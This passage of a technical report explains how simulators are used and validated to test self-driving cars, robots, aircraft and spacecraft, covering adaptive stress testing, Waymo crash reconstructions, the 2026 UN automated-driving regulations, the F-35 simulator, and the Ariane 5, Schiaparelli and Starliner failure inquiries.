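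Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because the expected result is the same as with plain sampling from their traffic model. They assume that this model represents real driving because it comes from real data. A city where drivers cut in more often than in Michigan would need a different p, and perhaps a newly trained network.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failures, without estimating how often the system fails overall. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that a tester can almost always produce a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. Engineers learn more from a crash that could happen through ordinary bad luck.

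In this method, a learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts of wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It receives reward for reaching a failure and for using likely disturbances on the way. A crash that needs three independent disturbances, each with a 1 in 10 chance, has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it earns more reward than a crash that needs one disturbance with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The program needs no information about how the system works. In one version, it controls only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and learns which seeds lead towards a failure.

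Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for near mid-air collisions and reported the results to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and searched for encounters in which only the new system failed. A developer of self-driving cars could use the same comparison to find out what a software update has made worse.

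*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It replaced the original search algorithm, which explores a tree of possible futures, with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network found failures that were more likely to occur, and it found them more efficiently.

Engineers can replay a failure found this way and look for its cause, but the probability of that one failure is not the overall failure rate. Suppose the most likely path to a crash has a probability of 1 in 10 billion per trip, and a million other paths each have a probability of 1 in 100 billion. Together, these paths cause a crash about once in 100,000 trips, 100,000 times as often as the most likely path alone. The ranking of failures also depends on p, so if engineers underestimate how often pedestrians hesitate, the search will favor crashes that don't involve hesitation.

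A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) explains that a program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to produce only those, and so miss failures that exist. Testers usually prevent this with a hint, such as extra reward for bringing the car closer to the pedestrian, but they may not know a good hint for every kind of failure. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for searches with few rewards along the way. It found crashes without hints in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods had found none.

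Testers can combine a search with importance sampling by using the failures the search finds to decide which events to make more common. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that accelerating a test can make the resulting probabilities misleading. Without weights that correct for how often the test produces these events, a tester would report the crash rate in the test rather than on the road.

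### Replaying fatal crashes

A tester can also start from a real crash. This removes any doubt that the event is possible, but someone has to reconstruct it from incomplete records.

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations of real crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a robotaxi service. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained usable records for 91 and excluded those that did not suit the simulation, such as crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records without knowing that the work was for Waymo.

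The team then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. The initiator was the driver whose unexpected action started the events, and the responder was the other driver. For instance, a driver who runs a red light is an initiator, and the driver of the car they hit is a responder.

Waymo's software does not speed. If the original driver was 20 miles per hour over the limit, a simulated car starting from the same place would reach the junction later and might miss the other car by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the starting point so that the two cars would collide if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the crash, which made the test harder.

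| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

Waymo (2021) announced that its software had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Its perfect score as initiator is not very surprising, because it avoided many of these crashes by stopping at red lights, yielding before a turn or staying in its lane. The responder simulations are more informative, because the software had to deal with someone else's mistake.

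The reconstructions covered a limited range of conditions. Each crash was simulated in only one version, apart from some variation in traffic-light timing. The roads were dry in every crash for which the police had recorded the surface. Records rarely described the surrounding traffic, so most simulations had no other vehicles that might have hidden the oncoming car. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, not their worst.

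Small errors can matter here, because a car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in a tenth of a second. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the crashes were only narrowly avoided. They ran each simulation five times, and the software avoided the crash either in all five runs or in none. This shows that the simulator's results were consistent, but all five runs used the same reconstruction, so they did not test the effect of errors in it.

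Human drivers also caused these crashes, so they include no mistakes peculiar to an automated driving system, such as misreading a sensor signal. Scanlon and colleagues say that other tests have to cover those mistakes. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor driving is enough on its own to decide that a system is ready.

Waymo also runs thousands of other collision scenarios, some drawn from human driving data and its own road tests and others entirely synthetic. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) argues that such tests need an accurate simulation of perception. Some earlier methods ignored perception or applied a single correction factor to the overall result.

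A newer approach generates new crashes that resemble recorded ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which divides a crash into four stages: a driver forms an intention, notices the risk, reacts and collides. The duration of each stage is closer to that in real crashes than it is with competing methods. CrashSim gives testers more examples of crashes by human drivers, but no evidence about how automated cars might cause crashes.

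### Choosing a reference driver

The Chandler study compared Waymo's software with the drivers who had been in the crashes. This comparison favours any replacement, because a fatal crash is on record only if the original drivers failed to prevent it. Police had reported many of these drivers as impaired. If Waymo had replaced them with randomly chosen human drivers, some of the replacements would also have avoided the crash.

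A follow-up paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), used a model driver called NIEON, who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. No real person drives like this all the time. The model predicts when such a driver would react, then brakes or swerves about as hard as people do in near-crashes. Its braking takes just under 0.3 seconds to reach a maximum of 8.3 m/s².

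In the 16 responder simulations where Waymo's software needed to brake or swerve hard, the software avoided 12 crashes and the model driver avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model driver by 84%.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on what the software is compared with. The software left 7% of the original risk, a 93% reduction, while the model of an attentive driver left 16%. The software's risk was therefore 56% lower than the model driver's. It was lower in all 16 cases, but the software avoided only two more crashes than the model driver, too few to estimate the difference precisely.

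The model driver also benefited from any cautious driving the software had already done, because it started with Waymo's speed and position just before the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues wanted to compare only the emergency reaction, and matching the starting conditions was a sensible way to isolate it. But the result does not show how an attentive person would have done driving the whole approach.

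To use NIEON, people must mark when each conflict begins to look surprising, which takes time. Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD, a model developed with TU Delft that needs no such marking and so could be used on thousands of scenarios. ReD continually updates its predictions of what other road users will do and can slow down before a conflict develops, so testers could use it as a comparison for more of the drive than the final reaction.

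### Scenes from learned world models

The methods described so far need either a list of possible events or a record of real ones. A world model is a neural network trained to predict how a scene will develop, and it can generate scenes that no engineer has built by hand.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator called the Waymo World Model. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a large and varied collection of videos and generates interactive 3D surroundings. Waymo trained it further to simulate the readings of its cars' cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

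Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change how the simulated car drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe a change in words, such as a different time of day or heavy snow. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and an elephant on the road. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected there.

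In a simulator, unlike in a replayed recording, the car can leave the original route. Simulators that rebuild a scene from recorded images break down visually when the car moves to a place the cameras never saw. The Waymo World Model fills in the missing parts with plausible ones, such as buildings, which may not match what is really there.

Waymo's announcement included no figures on how closely the generated readings match real ones. The lidar readings are a particular concern in unfamiliar scenes. Waymo says the model transfers knowledge from ordinary video to lidar, but video does not record how laser pulses reflect off floodwater. Video also gives little information about how deep the water is or whether a car would stall in it. A simulated flooded street could therefore look right in every image and still be a poor test of whether the car should drive on.

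### Video models that evaluate robots

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind adapted its Veo 2 video generator to a two-armed robot and compared the model with real trials. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to these with new movements, so the test is closed-loop. People then watch the generated video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

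The researchers tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as packing a lunch bag, and ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison. In ordinary scenes, the video model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

They then used an image editor to alter the scenes in four ways: a different background, a small toy nearby, a large toy nearby, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. To check the model's predictions, they recreated the altered scenes with real objects. For the best version of the policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06, or 6 percentage points. With only four changes to compare, though, unrelated numbers would correlate that strongly about 7%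 of the time.

The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. The team generated dangerous scenes too. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers repeated these scenes with real props, and the robot made the same mistakes.

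The model's videos lasted only 8 seconds each, and contact with small objects was often unrealistic. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. A mistake like this can turn a success into a failure or the reverse, and a tester who looks only at the success rate will not notice it.

### Checking a scene that nobody has observed

Choromanski and colleagues could check their altered scenes because they could build them on a table. Waymo could similarly recreate shallow floodwater on a test track, but not a tornado. Testers have to rely on indirect evidence for scenes that are too dangerous or expensive to build.

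A developer could test how well a model generates events it has never seen by removing all recordings of snow from the training data, asking the model to generate snow, and comparing the results with the removed recordings. This is hard to do with a model that was first trained on a huge collection of videos, because the developer would have to remove the snow from those as well. Success with snow would also be only weak evidence that the model can generate realistic floods.

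Engineers can also check parts of a scene separately. They could measure in a laboratory how lidar pulses reflect off water and compare the results with the generated readings. This would test the sensor data but not the behaviour of other drivers in a flood, who might stop, turn round or follow the car in front.

Until such checks exist, a generated scene is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the software drives into generated floodwater, engineers can investigate the decision and try to reproduce it on a track. If it stops, they learn only that it recognised the model's depiction of water.

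The simulator may also fail to expose the driving software's mistakes if the two learn from similar data. Suppose both learned from videos of cars driving safely through shallow puddles. The software might treat deep water as a puddle, and the simulator might then show the car getting through safely. Waymo did not say in its announcement how much the training data for its driving software and its world model overlap, so this weakness is possible but not documented.

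In the DeepMind experiment, the ordinary test scenes resembled the training data of both the policies and the video model, yet the predicted success rates were too low. The similarity therefore did not produce false confidence on average, but it could still have done so in particular situations.

Suppose a car fails in 2% of situations, and a simulator is wrong in 5% of situations in a way that hides any failure there. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the simulator hides one failure in 20, and the developer measures a failure rate of 1.9%. If the simulator is wrong in all the situations where the car fails, the developer measures a failure rate of zero. The simulator is right in 95% of situations in both cases, so the developer cannot distinguish them by measuring its overall accuracy. The developer would have to compare simulation with reality in the situations where the car fails,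 and would need real tests to find those situations.

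## How do regulators decide whether a simulator can be believed?

Regulators usually have no part in building the simulators that developers use for testing, and they can check only a few of the simulated results on a real road. They therefore need a credibility assessment, a documented judgement of whether a simulator is accurate enough for a stated use. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules on automated driving that require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible.

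### Who the UN rules bind

The two sets have largely the same technical content but belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, governments approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement also includes the United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to the 1958 Agreement.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
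|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Status in December 2026 | Draft, due to take effect around 30 January 2027 | Established on 24 June 2026 |
| Effect | Binds every party that does not opt out | Each party considers adopting some or all of it in national law, and may decline in writing |

Under the legal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the parties on 30 July, they have six months to object to Regulation 185, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. A country is not bound if it objects or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from the date it takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a start date roughly a month after the June vote, which is too early for Regulation 185 according to the legal notice.

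Twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online archive of vehicle rules. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting the text. A manufacturer has no duties under the global regulation until a country adopts it.

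### The safety case

To obtain approval, a manufacturer submits a safety case. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

The braking car's manufacturer might claim that it stops for a stationary obstacle anywhere in its ODD. The manufacturer could simulate thousands of combinations of speed, friction and delay, then repeat a few of them on a wet track with real brakes. Driving on public roads would show how slippery the roads in the ODD get and how far ahead the camera detects real objects.

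The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding risks, controlling software changes and responding to incidents. Auditors examine these procedures because the approved software will change. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report on their performance, and each car must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. According to UN News, the cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

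According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore cannot gain approval by tuning its software to a short list of published tests, but the result depends heavily on whether the assessor can recognise a weak argument.

### Origins in the 2022 guidelines

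The credibility assessment comes from the UN's New Assessment/Test Method, a set of guidelines that GlobalAutoRegs lists among the documents for WP.29's June 2022 session. The European Union put similar principles into law that August with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. In the regulation's introduction, the European Commission said that authorities needed criteria for judging manufacturers' results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains", meaning the simulator together with the programs and data that feed it.

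UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, applies similar principles to driver assistance, where a person must keep supervising the car. In July 2024, UN experts began turning the guidelines into draft provisions for the automated driving rules.

### The assessment step by step

The third annex of the EU regulation sets out the assessment in detail. The manufacturer first states what the toolchain is for and how serious the consequences would be if its results were wrong. The accuracy the toolchain needs depends on both.

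The manufacturer then explains how it manages its models and data. It records each version of the toolchain so that an assessor can trace a result to the version that produced it. It also records where the data came from and how good they are. The source matters because engineers who adjust friction until ten simulated stops match ten track tests cannot count those matches as validation, and need different track tests for that.

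The manufacturer must separately show that the people who validate the toolchain and those who use it have the necessary experience. Someone who did not build the simulator may not know, for instance, that its tyre model applies only to dry roads.

Next, engineers check the program for coding mistakes and for numerical errors, such as those caused by long time steps. They also run a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs one at a time or together to see which affect the result most. Those inputs need the most careful physical measurements.

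Validation compares the simulator's results with those of physical tests. The manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as stopping distance, and how closely the results must agree. It makes sense for the tolerance to depend on how close the simulated car comes to failing each test. An error of 1 m wouldn't change the result on the dry road, where the simulated car stops 4.1 m short of the obstacle, but it could turn a pass into a collision in a scenario where the car stops 0.5 m short.

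The manufacturer must also describe the remaining uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure. Suppose track measurements show only that the friction coefficient µ is between 0.6 and 0.8 and the delay is between 0.25 and 0.35 s. From 15 m/s, the stopping distance is then between 18.1 and 24.4 m, so the car always stops within the available 25 m. If µ could be as low as 0.58, the longest stopping distance would be 25.02 m, and the manufacturer could no longer claim that the car always stops in time.

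Finally, the manufacturer states the limits within which the toolchain is valid. A June 2026 amendment to the global regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, added a requirement that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. With a good statement of limits, an assessor can reject a simulated result that falls outside those limits without having to prove it wrong.

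### What the assessor can check

According to Sidley, authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests. WP.29 has not yet finalized the guidance on how assessors should use these powers. It received a draft in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

During the drafting, the engineering society SAE International proposed that an assessor could ask the manufacturer for missing scenarios or variations on tested ones. The assessor would also run confirmatory tests to check that the manufacturer's testing was accurate. GlobalAutoRegs notes an exception for drives on public roads, which nobody can repeat precisely. The European Commission proposed that confirmatory tests could be virtual if they stayed within the toolchain's scope. It also proposed that the tests could use conditions inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD.

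A virtual confirmatory test can expose a misreported result or a scenario that the manufacturer chose because it was easy. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test will repeat any errors in the simulator. To check the simulator, the assessor could pick a new case, have the manufacturer predict the outcome in simulation, and then run the case on a track.

Toolchains are also difficult to assess because they contain many models. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five assessment frameworks, including the EU rules and a NASA standard, and concludes that all five suit single models better than combinations of models. It describes the EU rules as general and qualitative.

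Small errors in separate models can combine to change a test's outcome, just as a slightly higher speed, longer delay and lower friction together made the braking car hit the obstacle. To rule this out, the manufacturer would have to validate the whole toolchain as well as its parts.

### Coverage without a fixed number

Developers must also show that they tested enough kinds of situation. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. They require the manufacturer to:

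- describe how it finds and generates scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures;
- explain how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, including those where the system must fall back to a safe response;
- give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" that it uses to judge whether coverage of the ODD and its boundaries is reasonable.

The assessor then judges whether the simulated, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. The evidence should include conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD. Coverage can refer to both the scenarios the manufacturer ran and the driving skills the car showed in them.

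None of the quoted paragraphs sets a minimum coverage percentage. If two manufacturers run the same tests in light and heavy rain, one that divides rain into two levels has 100% coverage, while one that divides it into ten has 20%. An assessor can interpret the percentage only after examining how the manufacturer defined its categories.

Some of Foretellix's conclusions go further than the passages it quotes. It says that miles driven do not count as evidence, but road testing is one of the three required kinds of test. It also calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion. An assessor can reject a safety case for poor coverage, but must judge what counts as reasonable. Its claim that no earlier regulation required coverage of the ODD is also doubtful, because EU Regulation 2022/1426 already required authorities to assess whether a manufacturer's safety concept addressed the relevant traffic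 scenarios.

The Commission's proposed guidance on scenario selection encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and how many. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the revised wording dropped references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. A manufacturer could follow the guidance without stating, for example, that it is 95% confident its failure rate is below some limit.

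### Simulation evidence in four jurisdictions

In the European Union, national authorities or the technical services they appoint assess an automated driving system before approval. A 2026 amendment keeps this procedure and adds requirements for automated valet parking. The EU's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance with an appendix on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

The United States has no equivalent check before sale, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a year-long consultation in July 2026, and the new guidance may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. No federal approval depends on validating a simulator, but an American developer may still have good reasons to do so, such as persuading its own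 engineers or defending itself in court.

Britain is a party to the 1958 Agreement, and its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also created a national system for authorising self-driving vehicles. The British law firm Shoosmiths stresses in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single validation method is sufficient under the UN rules. Britain and the European Commission have since proposed using Regulation 185 as the model for virtual testing in other vehicle rules. Experts working on that proposal have not yet agreed on credibility levels, safety margins or the qualifications that authorities need.

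China's representative said in January 2026 that its regulation built on the draft global text and added more detailed provisions. These countries therefore differ mainly in whether anyone must examine the simulation evidence before the car goes on sale, and less in what they consider good evidence.

### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The American military also had to decide whether a combat simulator could be believed before it could finish testing the F-35 fighter. Military crews fly new aircraft on realistic missions, a stage called initial operational testing, before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production. The F-35's test plan included flights over real ranges and 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland.

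The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, wanted these missions to include modern enemy defences in realistic numbers, but a test range has only a limited set of systems that imitate such defences. General Trey Rawls, who commanded the Air Force's test centre, AFOTEC, called the simulator the only place for complex testing in a secure, realistic environment.

Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, had been developing a different simulator for the purpose. In 2015, the F-35 program office moved the work to a government team, and DOT&E's annual reports then recorded repeated delays.

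| Year of report | State of the simulator |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The team had nearly finished connecting the model of the aircraft to the simulated threats |
| 2020 | More than three years late; completion of the tests expected in the second half of 2021 |
| 2021 | No official date for the 64 trials |
| 2022 | Trials due to end in August 2023, a date that DOT&E considered at risk |
| 2023 | All 64 trials completed in September |

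Much of the remaining work in 2021 was validation, in which the team had to compare both separate components and the whole system with flight-test data before the military could accredit the simulator for the trials. New faults kept appearing during validation. In 2020, DOT&E was also concerned that the program office had put the simulator under its training division, because the trials still required enough fidelity for accreditation. A simulator can be useful for teaching pilots but too inaccurate to measure how well the aircraft fights.

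The program certified the simulator in September 2023, on the recommendation of the military's operational testers. The simulator still fell short of its requirements in 65 ways, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, and the program planned to correct these before and during the next round of tests. Certifying a simulator with known faults can be reasonable, because accreditation is for a particular use and a fault may not affect that use. But we can't tell from the count alone how many of the 65 faults could have changed the result of a mission.

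The trials ended on 21 September, about six years after the simulator was originally due to be ready. By then, Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2023). Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023) explained that DOT&E still had to analyse the data before the production decision, which the Pentagon took in March 2024. The validation rules partly worked. The testers refused to count missions from an unaccredited simulator, but the military still bought hundreds of aircraft in the meantime.

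### Beyond the tested points

Flight data could show whether the simulated F-35 flew and sensed like the real one, but not directly whether a battle against dense modern defences would go as it did in the simulator, because nobody had flown such a battle. Any credibility assessment faces the same difficulty, because physical tests support a simulator best in conditions close to those tested, while developers most want simulation for conditions too dangerous or rare to test.

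Even ordinary driving includes many conditions that physical tests don't cover. Suppose a scenario has 12 parameters, and track tests cover the middle 80% of each parameter's range. If the simulator draws each parameter evenly and independently from its full range, only 0.8¹², or about 7%, of the simulated cases fall within the tested range on all 12. If sensitivity analysis shows that only three parameters affect the result, 0.8³, or about 51%, of the cases fall within the tested range on those three, and the rest still depend on extrapolation.

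Extrapolation can fail even when the simulator matches every physical test. For example, a simulator that uses a friction coefficient of 0.4 on wet roads at all speeds may agree well with track tests at 8, 10 and 12 m/s. At 25 m/s, it would predict a stopping distance of 87 m. But tyres can lose grip at higher speeds as water builds up beneath them, and if the coefficient falls to 0.25, the car would need 135 m.

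The UN's 2022 guidelines recommend that manufacturers justify any extrapolation beyond the conditions they validated. For the wet road, a manufacturer could measure the tyre's grip at high speed on a laboratory rig and put the results into the simulator. It could also limit the car to 12 m/s in heavy rain, which would remove the untested speeds from the ODD. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that validation under these guidelines supports a bounded assessment but does not establish that the car perceives its surroundings reliably or drives safely everywhere.

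Such a justification is easier for tyres than for a neural network, whose output can change unexpectedly when the light changes slightly. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider systems in which a single network performs the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns included that the network's decisions are hard to understand and its behaviour is hard to reproduce.

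Monitoring after release provides another check. Suppose a simulator predicts one near miss per 100,000 km. In 10 million km, a fleet should then have about 100, with a typical random variation of 10. If it has 150, the simulator's prediction is almost certainly too low, and engineers can look for the cause before there are enough crashes to compare.

The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Near misses can therefore reveal some errors in a simulator fairly soon after release, but only for dangers that the cars meet often enough for near misses to be counted.

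## Which accidents have inquiries traced to something a simulation left out?

Spacecraft engineers usually can't wait for near misses to accumulate, because a first flight may be the first time the whole system runs in real conditions. When a flight fails, an official inquiry often examines the earlier tests. The inquiries into the Ariane 5 rocket, the Schiaparelli Mars lander and the Starliner capsule all examined flight software that acted without a pilot, and they reported what the simulations contained.

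### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the launch sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the accident to a number that grew too large for its allotted space in the computer's memory.

Two identical inertial units measured Ariane 5's orientation and movement, one supplying the main computer and the other on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, keeping it running allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, since a new alignment took at least 45 minutes. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but engineers kept it so the two rockets would share software.

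The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the value had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit, and grew in proportion to speed, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5.

Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

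When the conversion failed, the backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit ran the same software and failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. The backup could protect against a random hardware fault, but not against a design error in both units. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

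Engineers had two main opportunities to find the error. One was when they tested the inertial unit by itself, in conditions harsher than they expected on Ariane 5. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit with the motion it would measure in flight. Lions and the other board members concluded that testers would have exposed the failure if they had fed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable rotated it.

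The other opportunity came in closed-loop simulations of the complete flight. Engineers ran many of these, including the planned trajectory, with much of the real equipment connected. But software modules took the place of the inertial units. The project had originally chosen to include the real units, as in hardware-in-the-loop testing, and changed its mind in 1992 for four reasons:

- The unit was supposed to have passed its own qualification tests already.
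- The electronics that would create its artificial signals were not precise enough for testing navigation.
- Engineers could simulate the unit's failures only with a model.
- The unit worked in cycles of 1 millisecond and the simulation in cycles of 6 milliseconds, which made them harder to connect.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid. It still thought engineers should have given up some precision to test the whole system, since they could check the precision of the guidance separately. Engineers had tested the real unit and simulated the new trajectory, but never ran the two together.

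Investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with trajectory data from the flight. The board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off and adding trajectory data to specifications and tests. It also called for complete closed-loop simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible.

### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a later mission. It crashed on 19 October 2016. According to *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry report, the trouble began when the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound. The lander swung back and forth so fast that its rotation sensor reached the highest rate it could measure (saturation) and set a warning flag.

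The guidance software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up its rotation over time. While the flag was on, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when the lander was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165°, which put the lander nearly upside down in the software's calculation.

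Engineers had expected the flag to stay on for 15 milliseconds. If the sensor's maximum rate was 165° per second, an error of 165° would take one second to build up, while 15 milliseconds would add only about 2.5°.

Almost a minute later, the lander switched on its radar. The software calculated its altitude as

altitude = r · cos θ

where r is the distance to the ground along the radar beam and θ is the beam's angle from straight down. The cosine is negative for angles between 90° and 180°. With r = 3.7 km and θ = 165°, the calculated altitude is −3.6 km, far below ground.

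The software detected that the radar disagreed with the other measurements. But its designers had assumed that only a radar fault could cause this, and had decided that the lander must use the radar anyway because it could not land without it. The software therefore combined correct distances with the wrong orientation. It released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters for three seconds and turned them off. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

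Before the flight, engineers had relied on a single simulator to check that the whole descent would work. They set safety margins by running it many times with randomly varied conditions, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. The simulator's parachute model assumed that the parachute's position at the start of inflation depended on the lander's orientation when it fired the parachute, but in NASA's experience the two were not correlated. The model also left out sideways movement and the rapid changes in the parachute's area that occur at supersonic speeds.

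The inquiry board calculated that the changes in area alone could explain the violent swinging. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) simulated the parachute with its own, more detailed model, and many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. The board concluded that engineers should have expected the sensor to saturate.

More runs of the original simulator would not have accounted for the missing forces. But some runs before the flight had produced rotation rates above 150° per second, and engineers did not investigate how much higher the rate could go if several conditions were unfavourable at once.

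The sensor model was wrong too. The main contractor had written it instead of the sensor's supplier. When the sensor arrived, nobody measured how long the flag lasted, and nobody tested the sensor's behaviour at saturation afterwards. A test bench included a real sensor, but engineers could not give it artificial motion, so they could not use it in closed-loop tests of the guidance. Tolker-Nielsen says the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag, despite the faulty parachute model.

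ESA's early update, *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*, reported that simulations of the control system reproduced the crash when engineers supplied the erroneous data. The inquiry board recommended a better parachute model, validation of equipment models by their suppliers, and deliberate tests of the worst expected conditions. For the next mission, it also suggested a simple model that applies an oscillating pull to the lander. The board also recommended that the software reject impossible results, such as a negative altitude or a change from 3.7 km to below ground in one second, a check that requires no knowledge of supersonic parachutes.

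### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, began its first orbital flight on 20 December 2019, without a crew. The capsule was supposed to set its clock from the rocket's computer in the final part of the countdown, after the rocket had established the correct time relative to lift-off. According to NASA's summary of the joint review with Boeing, a coding error made the capsule read the time before that point.

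Starliner's clock was wrong by about 11 hours. The capsule separated from the rocket as planned but did not perform the engine burn into orbit, because according to its clock the time for the burn had passed many hours earlier. Communication problems delayed controllers on the ground, and by the time they commanded a burn, the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station. It landed two days after launch.

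Boeing had tested the software in segments. NASASpaceflight (2020) reports that one test ran from the countdown to separation from the rocket, and another from separation through the orbital burn. The first test included the faulty clock reading but ended before it could affect a manoeuvre. The second did not include the reading and presumably started with a correct time supplied by the testers, since a wrong one would have made the burn fail.

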